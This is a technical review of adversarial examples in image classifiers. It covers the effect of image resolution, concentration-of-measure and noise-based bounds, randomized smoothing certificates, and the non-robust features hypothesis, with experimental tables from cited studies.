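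Adversarial training weakened the dependence of vulnerability on image size and, when strong enough, removed it. Accuracy began to fall only when the dependence was almost gone. At every size, the networks reached about the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, as if training had shrunk the images back to 32 × 32. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem allows this. On the training images, the slopes became independent of size even without adversarial training, so their growth with size on test images is partly a failure to generalise.

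Network design also had some influence. Layers that average neighbouring values have smaller weights than the usual random ones, and the theory predicts that a network could avoid the √d growth by shrinking the image only through averaging. In experiments at the original CIFAR-10 size, networks with averaging layers were more robust than others of similar accuracy, but less robust than the theory predicted.

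In an enlarged image, the pixels within a block are always equal, so training examples don't show how the network should respond when those pixels differ. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) studied such unused directions, in which the data do not vary, in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. They estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary locally in only about 9 to 32 independent directions out of 3,072, depending on the method. For clustered data and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to convergence, they proved that the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks as the number of unused directions grows, even though the networks still classify unperturbed data correctly.

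Their proof depends on each cluster having a small random offset in the extra directions, which the network learns to use. Exact copies of pixels contain no such offset. Haldar and colleagues point out that, without it, training to convergence removes the network's weights in the unused directions, and any that remain come from the random starting weights and from stopping training early. The √d growth on enlarged CIFAR-10 images is therefore probably left over from initialisation. With real photographs, a network may also learn to rely on weak cues in rarely used directions.

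The real detail in larger photographs can also help a defender. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues grouped about 80,000 ImageNet photographs into 12 classes at 256 × 256 pixels, then trained networks on these and on shrunken versions. After ordinary training, networks trained on larger images were again more vulnerable, but adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

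### The same photographs at four resolutions

The study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues is the most extensive test of resolution so far. They started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that each version showed the same scene. Their three datasets were:

- VegSeed, 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
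- ResynthDB, 17,411 AI-generated images, which the classifier has to attribute to one of ten generators.

They combined four network designs with four training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, training on images cleaned by JPEG compression, and training on images cleaned by a denoising network. Three of the designs (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth adds a small classifier to CLIP, an OpenAI image encoder whose weights stayed fixed. They used a separate network for each combination of design, training method, dataset and resolution, for a total of 192 networks.

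The attack followed the network's gradient in small steps and stopped at the first wrong label, which gave an estimate of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would fool the network on each image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then calculated the MSE that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this MSE for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, about 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB. On Food-30, the MSE fell with every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of design and training method.

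But a perturbation with a lower MSE isn't necessarily shorter. The table converts MSE to ℓ2 length for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust network on Food-30 at every resolution. The last column gives the ℓ2 length the perturbation would have had if the MSE had stayed at its value for 64 pixels.

| Pixels per side | Pixel values | MSE needed | ℓ2 length needed | ℓ2 length at constant MSE |
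|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 | 12.3 |

When the side of the image grew from 64 to 400 pixels, a factor of 6.25, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed for an attack grew by a factor of only 2.6. The typical change per pixel value (the square root of the MSE) fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 steps on the 0–255 scale. The larger images were therefore easier to attack relative to their size, though they required a larger total ℓ2 change.

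These results lie between the two theoretical predictions. If raising the resolution had only rescaled robustness, as it does for the best classifier of enlarged digits, the MSE would have stayed constant. If the networks had behaved like untrained ones, the ℓ2 length would have stayed constant and the MSE would have fallen 39-fold, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixel values as the smallest.

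Some networks did worse than both predictions. On ResynthDB, the MSE for the undefended ResNet-50 fell 132-fold, and even the ℓ2 length needed to fool it fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more where classification depends on weak cues, as it may in identifying which generator made an image.

Accuracy on unperturbed images, by contrast, was typically higher for larger images, so a high-resolution network could still label more images correctly than a low-resolution one under very small perturbations.

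Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. They proved that if class densities are bounded and every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube, the relative extra MSE for a targeted attack approaches zero as n grows. In the experiments, the average targeted attack on Food-30 needed 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. The ratio also fell on VegSeed, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

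### Localization leaves the cube bound empty

The cube theorem might seem to explain the trend, since for a fixed density cap and MSE its guarantee becomes stronger as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore measured how localized the image classes were. They drew the smallest box that contained all of a class's images, with its sides along the class's principal components, and calculated a localization rate

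λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

Even a constant positive λ would mean that the classes are localized, but the average λ rose with resolution on all three datasets.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) has a density cap of at least e^(λn), so the cube theorem guarantees nothing below a radius of about √(λn/π). With λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072, this radius is about 28, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random images in the cube. For VegSeed at 96 × 96 pixels, the radius is about 160, and opposite corners of the cube are 166 apart.

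The theorem's guarantee applies only once the MSE reaches about λ/π. For VegSeed at 64 × 64 pixels, this threshold is 0.58, almost 900 times the MSE that was enough to fool the most robust network on those images. The theorem therefore can't explain why attacks became easier.

The volume estimates rely on altered copies of a few original images, which is a serious weakness. A class needs more images than each image has pixel values, or the box is flat in some directions and has no volume. At 96 × 96 pixels, an image has 27,648 values, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore used flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression to create at least 30,000 images per class. When the number of images barely exceeds the number of dimensions, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are, which inflates λ. For 30,000 independent images,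 this would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.4 at 96 × 96, well below the measured increases. But the altered copies aren't independent, so the error could be much larger.

For the theorem to guarantee anything at the MSE that fooled the most robust VegSeed network at 64 pixels, λ would have to be below about 0.002, not 1.82. Even a large error in λ would not account for that difference.

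A robust classifier also needs the classes to be separate, which the rising λ doesn't show. With all classes of the VegSeed dataset taken together, λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31, so much of the localization is common to all the images. Neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which shrinks the volume without moving the classes apart.

### What else changed with resolution?

The 2026 experiments used the same scenes at every resolution, but other factors could have contributed to the trend. The number of training images stayed fixed while the number of pixel values grew 39-fold, so the same amount of data had to constrain the networks along many more input directions. The convolutional networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, usually at about 224 pixels per side, and may have adapted better to some of the four resolutions than to others.

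Adversarial training may also have been weaker for larger images. The training attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had that ℓ2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, the attack could move an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 2 at any resolution. Training at constant MSE would have required that limit to grow from 2 at 64 pixels to 12.5 at 400. Weaker adversarial training can't explain the trend in networks trained without it.

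All the measurements came from one family of gradient attacks, which can miss perturbations smaller than the ones they find. If this happened more often on small images, the trend would look steeper than it is. The problem is greatest for the JPEG and denoising defences, which can make gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples.

The undefended version of CLIP was easier to fool on larger images, even though the classifier resized every input to 224 × 224 before the encoder received it. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the MSE needed to fool it fell 6.5-fold on Food-30, 10-fold on VegSeed and 26-fold on ResynthDB. Neither a larger network input nor a change in the encoder's weights can explain this. One likely cause is that the attacker could use finer patterns on larger images, whereas a perturbation of a 64 × 64 image becomes smooth when the classifier enlarges it. This can't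 be the whole cause, because the MSE on Food-30 still fell by almost half between 256 and 400 pixels, and both sizes are larger than the encoder's input. When the classifier shrinks an image, it may give some pixels little weight, and an attacker can keep the MSE lower by leaving those pixels unchanged.

Other experiments show no general decline in robustness as resolution rises. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, adversarially trained networks at 224 pixels per side and then tested them at other resolutions with a fixed ℓ∞ radius. At a radius of 4/255, their best network's robust accuracy was 56.1% at 224 pixels, 57.3% at 256 and 56.6% at 320, although they had expected larger images to favour the attacker, who can change more pixels. Most of the gain at 256 pixels came from better accuracy on unattacked images, since about 74% of correctly classified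 images were still classified correctly under attack at both 224 and 256. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 31.0% at 256, then fell to 27.9% at 320. Only the test resolution changed, so these results don't show how training at each resolution would affect robustness.

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) also found mixed results. When a defence cleaned the input, ImageNet networks for larger images were more robust to small perturbations but lost accuracy faster as the allowed perturbation grew. Without a defence, accuracy under attack was at most 3.1% at every image size, too low to reveal a trend.

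The averaging argument implies that higher resolution did not make the trend in the 2026 study unavoidable, whatever its cause. On Food-30, fooling the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 256 pixels took an MSE of 0.87 × 10⁻⁴. Fooling a classifier that averaged each 4 × 4 block of pixels and passed the result to the network for 64-pixel images should have taken about 3.16 × 10⁻⁴, or 3.7 times as much. The figure is approximate because the study shrank its images by interpolation instead of block averaging. The combined classifier would probably also be less accurate on unaltered images. But it would receive the same high-dimensional images as the 256-pixel network, so their dimension alone can't explain why that network was easier to fool.

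## Do errors under random noise imply adversarial examples nearby?

Natural images turned out not to be concentrated enough for the conditional claim to explain adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by studying noisy copies of a single image. Adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel turns one photograph into a cloud of possible images. The cloud is concentrated however photographs are distributed, because its shape comes entirely from the noise. If a classifier mislabels part of the cloud, the theorems for Gaussian space limit how far away its errors can be.

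### From an error rate to a distance

Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. The true label of a noisy copy is assumed to be the same as that of x. Suppose the error region is a half-space whose flat boundary passes at distance d from x. A noisy copy is an error only if the noise carries it more than d towards the boundary. The part of Gaussian noise that points in any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so the error rate under noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

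d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33 and d is about 0.23. The formula does not include the number of pixel values, n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, depends on it.

| Pixel values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet, 224 × 224) | 39 | 0.23 |

At ImageNet size, the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the original photograph than a typical noisy copy is. The noise changes a typical pixel value by roughly 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is easy to see. The perturbation that reaches the nearest error has length 0.23, and if spread evenly over the photograph, it would change each value by about 0.15 of a step.

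High dimension therefore explains how a classifier can classify an image correctly after 99% of random changes of length 39 and still misclassify it after a chosen change of length 0.23. It doesn't explain why the boundary is only 0.23 away, since a classifier whose input is just three numbers would have its boundary at the same distance if it had the same error rate under noise. Moving the boundary to 0.5, the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, would require cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to about 3 in ten million.

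### What is proved, and about which images?

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of a flat boundary, but only for the noisy copies. If an error region of any shape has probability μ in the cloud, the share of noisy copies within ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). Setting this bound to one half shows that, for μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 99% within 0.47. The conditional claim is therefore proven for noisy images, for every classifier.

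The original image is atypical of its noise cloud because it lies at the centre, while almost all noisy copies lie at a distance close to σ√n from it. A classifier could be right inside a ball around an ImageNet photograph and wrong everywhere outside, with the ball just large enough to contain 99% of the noisy copies. Half of the copies would then lie within about 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the photograph itself would be 39 away from the nearest error. Only measurements can establish whether real networks behave like this classifier or like the half-space.

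The theorem also requires an error rate for each image, because a few difficult images could account for a high average. Ford and colleagues measured these rates for a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.1, the network mislabelled at least 1 in 1,000 of the noisy copies for about 40% of the test images. If the boundary were flat, it would be at most 0.31 from each of those images.

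### How closely do trained networks follow the formula?

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained on noisy images. They also tested two Inception v3 networks on ImageNet, one trained with noise and one without. The training noise went up to σ = 0.4. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1.

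If boundaries were flat, the distance would be 2.33 times that σ. In plots of medians over groups of 50 images, most points lay close to the line this formula gives. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

Single images fit the formula less closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04. From that rate, the formula predicts that the boundary with "frog" is about 0.11 away (the paper gives 0.081), and the attack found an error at 0.16. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at 0.25, and the attack found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, so a prediction based on one wrong label can miss a much closer error.

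Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each copy. For all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error found came close to the isoperimetric limit. As on the concentric spheres, the errors were about as far away as the networks' error rates allowed, although an attack can overestimate the distance.

The fit for clean images does not show that errors under noise cause adversarial examples. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under noise is another measure of the distance to the boundary, and anything that brings the boundary closer to an image makes that image more vulnerable to both noise and adversarial perturbations.

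A network can resist small adversarial perturbations and still be less accurate under random noise than an ordinary network. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues withstands small ℓ∞ perturbations, but it labels only 78.2% of digits correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat, because the network seems to have learned to round pixel values to black or white.

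### Why do large random changes so rarely find the error?

Networks can withstand heavy random noise yet misclassify an image after a tiny, deliberately chosen change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already measured this difference in *Robustness of classifiers*. As on the sphere, most of a random step in n dimensions runs parallel to a flat boundary, so reaching one at distance r takes a random perturbation of length about √n · r. At ImageNet size, that is almost 390 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for curved boundaries that are nearly flat over that distance.

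They also considered an attacker who is limited to m randomly chosen directions but can pick the best combination of them. This attacker needs a perturbation of length about √(n/m) · r. With 1% of the directions, the perturbation has to be only ten times as long as the smallest possible one, and may still be too faint to see. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even when m was 1% of n. The boundaries of these networks were therefore flat enough for the formula to be accurate.

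Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random tests reveal a nearby boundary. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and one draws a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million. The result holds for any distribution of images.

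Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and also used two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each image, they searched along the gradient for the shortest perturbation that fooled the network, up to a length of 5 for the CIFAR-10 networks. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times that length on each image for which they had found one.

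| Network | Correctly labelled images fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by any of 2,000 random perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs (median) | 90.0% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | 1.4% |

Random perturbations caused errors less often in the higher dimension, as the formula predicts. But for CIFAR-10, the formula would predict a value near zero in the last column if the attack had found the nearest errors. The attack searched only one direction per image, so it probably missed closer errors. If the nearest errors were about 0.6 times as far away as those the attack found, one error in 2,000 random perturbations would be unsurprising.

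Sutton and colleagues also built a model that combines high accuracy, adversarial vulnerability and stability under random noise. Each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane midway between them. The density of each class is at most a constant A times the uniform density on its ball. With A = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072 dimensions, the balls overlap heavily, but the classifier mislabels at most about one point in ten million. This is because nearly all points in a high-dimensional ball lie close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary. Nearly all points are therefore also close to the boundary, and a chosen perturbation of length 0.2 can push more than 99.9999% of them across it. Random perturbations of up to that length cause an error at most about once in 44,000 tries.

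The gap between the typical points and the cut is essential. In a variant, the classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Typical points lie about 1/√n from the cut, and a random perturbation moves them towards or away from it by a similar amount, so a constant share of random perturbations succeeds in any dimension. Both versions require that the classes have no high density peaks. They show that the three properties can occur together, but not that photographs are arranged this way.

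Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is a poor way to detect vulnerability, whereas Ford and colleagues recommend testing networks on noise. They disagree because they consider noise of different sizes. For ImageNet-sized images, noise must be about 170 times as long as the distance to the decision boundary to cause errors in 1% of cases, and Sutton and colleagues only tested noise up to ten times that distance.

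### Why is the error rate under noise not zero?

Like the sphere theorem, the formula takes the error rate as given, so it leaves unexplained why networks make errors on noisy images. The information lost to noise is unlikely to fully explain these errors, because people recognise noisy images better than networks do, as Ford and colleagues note.

Training on noise doesn't remove the errors either. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.025, test accuracy was 94.8%. The network did not generalise well to new noisy images, and the isoperimetric inequality does not explain this failure of learning.

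If noise error and adversarial distance are linked, improving one should improve the other. Adversarial training did make the CIFAR-10 network more accurate under noise. On images with shot noise, a grain like that of photographs taken in low light, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 82.8%. But accuracy on foggy images fell from 90.4% to 72.7%, so the benefit did not extend to every kind of corruption. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers did not improve performance under noise, so testing with noise is a useful check on claims of robustness.

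Conversely, training on noise increased the distance to the nearest error, but less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found hardly any benefit from it on CIFAR-10, and a large loss of accuracy. The results may differ partly because they recorded whether any perturbation up to length 5 fooled the network. That is ten times the usual radius, and a test at that radius can easily miss a moderate increase in distance.

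### Turning accuracy under noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise when the classifier runs, as well as in training. The smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an image with an ordinary "base" classifier and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the base classifier gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation shorter than

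R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. With two classes, R equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the half-space distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for μ = 1 − p_A.

The formula is the same because the half-space is again the extreme case. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all base classifiers with a given p_A, the top label's probability falls fastest for the one whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Even then, that probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until the length ‖δ‖ reaches R. The error rate under noise therefore sets a lower limit on the distance from the original image to a change in the smoothed classifier's label, whereas for the base classifier it set an upper limit on the distance from noisy copies to errors.

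Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label stays the same within that radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
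| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

So for at least 49% of these images, high dimension does not force errors within a radius of 0.5. Adding more noise can extend this robustness to a larger radius, but it hides more of the picture.

Certifying one image also takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%. Smoothing keeps σ fixed, so the length of its noise grows with √n, and the number of samples needed for a given p_A does not depend on n. Sutton and colleagues argue that methods of this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n, but that holds for noise whose total length is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary.

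### Does high dimension limit smoothing?

The ℓ2 radius R does not depend on n. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an ℓ2 limit by Wu and colleagues that contains a factor of 5/√n, but this factor multiplies a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that length is about σ√n, so the limit is roughly 5σ at any image size.

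For ℓ∞ attacks, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a fixed σ, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all pixel values. Independent noise typically changes this sum by σ√n, because most of it cancels, while an attacker who raises every value by ε changes it by nε. An ε of the order of σ/√n is therefore enough to change the label. The result covers a wide class of noise distributions, and for noise drawn uniformly from a cube the limit is even smaller, proportional to 1/n.

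With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99%, the two-class formula gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of about 5.4 steps on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, but only 0.8 steps for ImageNet. Certifying the usual four steps on ImageNet would require a σ of about 2.6, more than twice the full range of a pixel value.

Higher resolution alone doesn't necessarily make this worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of an image remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks reduces a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 and cuts the noise's standard deviation σ to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate four times the σ. This cancels the effect of the larger √n, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

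The limit found by Kumar and colleagues also applies only to guarantees based on how often each label appears under noise, and these guarantees must hold for every possible base classifier. At σ = 1, such a guarantee at a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet would require the base classifier to mislabel fewer than about one in two billion noisy copies of an image. Yet Singh and colleagues' best network withstood strong attacks at that radius on more than half of ImageNet images, so a classifier may be robust even if smoothing cannot certify that it is.

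## Do adversarial perturbations exploit predictive features of the data?

Concentration theorems limit how far away a classifier's errors can be, even if the inputs that a network wrongly labels "truck" have nothing in common with trucks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks learn faint patterns that help to predict the labels of natural photographs, and attacks that make a network label a horse "truck" add patterns typical of trucks.

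### Which features can an attacker reverse?

Ilyas and colleagues define features for problems with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It might measure how furry an image looks, or the strength of a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
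- A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of every image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards a feature for predicting the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse it.

Non-robust features don't require high dimension. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same spread, for which the best classifier gives more weight to features that vary less. Suppose each input is two independent numbers. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A classifier that uses only the first number is right on 97.7% of inputs. The best classifier uses both and is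 right on about 99.995%, but it weights the second number 28 times as heavily. A perturbation of length 0.14 therefore moves an average input to its decision boundary, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the first number.

They also prove that, for a given total variance, an attacker can cause the least extra loss when the data vary equally in all directions. This is also the case in which a Gaussian distribution is most concentrated, according to Prescott and colleagues' formula. In this model, then, the explanations based on features and on concentration of measure imply opposite conclusions about which data are the most vulnerable.

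### Training images stripped to robust features

To test their account on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features. They treated the numbers in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the features it uses. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until its numbers matched those of the training image, then gave it the training image's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores still comes from the unrelated image, so it shouldn't predict the label.

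They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second dataset using the features of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with ℓ2 attacks.

| Training images | Training | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
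| Robust features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

All four networks classify the same test images, each with 3,072 pixel values. Changing the training images raised accuracy under adversarial perturbations of radius 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%, so neither the input dimension nor ordinary training makes such low accuracy unavoidable.

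The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and its advantage shrinks at larger radii. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their new network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network had 61.6%. They attribute the loss to non-robust features that the new network learned from the supposedly robust images. When they repeated the construction with this network's features, the results looked much like those from an ordinary network.

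*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that this could happen if a non-robust feature responds to a small part of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An image of a whole dog would then also teach the network to rely on the nose, which an attacker can imitate with a small change to the image. In that case, removing non-robust features from a dataset would also remove much of what people see in it.

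### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether the perturbations carry information about the class they make a network predict. They perturbed every training image, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, to make an ordinary network return a chosen wrong label. They then gave each perturbed image that wrong label and trained a new network on the relabeled images. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labeled "frog", and only a perturbation too faint to see connects it to that label.

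In one version they chose the wrong labels at random. In the other they used the next class on the list, so they labeled every dog "frog" and every cat "deer". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean test images with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet images in nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

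Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The next-class result is more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content would call clean dogs "frog" and get almost everything wrong. The trained network gave this shifted label for only 16.2% of test images and the true label for 43.7%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the resulting images gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test images and the true label for 5.8%.

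The random-label version is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. Its robust features start out unrelated to the label, so an attack towards "frog" may add a trace of a robust frog feature, enough for a new network to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten provably robust features. A linear classifier using only those features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when trained on the random-label version, but 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the next-class version. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the next-class result.

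*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two situations that the experiment distinguishes. An attack might exploit an oddity of one network that has no bearing on natural images. A new network trained on such perturbations would learn the oddity and fail on clean test images. Alternatively, the attack might change patterns that also distinguish natural images, in which case the new network should succeed, as it did. Concentration of measure implies that some error lies nearby, but it gives no reason to expect that training on perturbations that lead to such errors would help another network recognize a frog.

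Ilyas and colleagues accept that high dimension may set some limit on robustness for standard datasets. But they argue that concentration of measure can't fully explain what happens in practice, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on those datasets. They also object that explanations based on random noise don't explain why classifiers make errors under noise. Non-robust features may be the reason, since noise should disturb faint patterns more than obvious ones.

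### How can thousands of weak features make a fragile classifier?

Explanations based on features and on dimension partly overlap. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which both contribute to adversarial examples. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of d weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

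Let d be 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, and let η be 3/√3072, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52.2% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 weak features keeps the mean at 0.054 but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√3072, or about 0.018. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, about 0.11, towards the wrong class. Each shift is only about a ninth of the noise in that feature, but the shifts all point the same way, so they don't cancel in the average. The average moves from +0.054 to −0.054, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically move the average by only 0.002.

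The next table keeps the accuracy of the average at 99.9% by setting η = 3/√d.

| Weak features | Accuracy of one feature | ℓ∞ shift that reverses the average | ℓ2 length of that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84.1% | 2.0 | 6 |
| 3,072 | 52.2% | 0.11 | 6 |
| 150,528 | 50.3% | 0.015 | 6 |

Each feature is informative and hard to reverse when there are nine, but weak when there are thousands. Because there are so many weak features, their average is both accurate and easy to reverse with an ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to reverse the average stays the same, but it becomes small relative to the noise, whose typical length is √d.

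The averaging rule has an error rate of 0.13%, and its boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the centre of each class. No rule that uses only the weak features can have a lower error rate, because the classes overlap. The isoperimetric inequality also applies here, so no rule that makes at least that many errors on a class can keep more than half of the class's weak-feature vectors farther than 3 from an error. In this problem, the features determine the smallest possible error rate, and geometry then limits how far most of these vectors can be from an error in ℓ2 distance.

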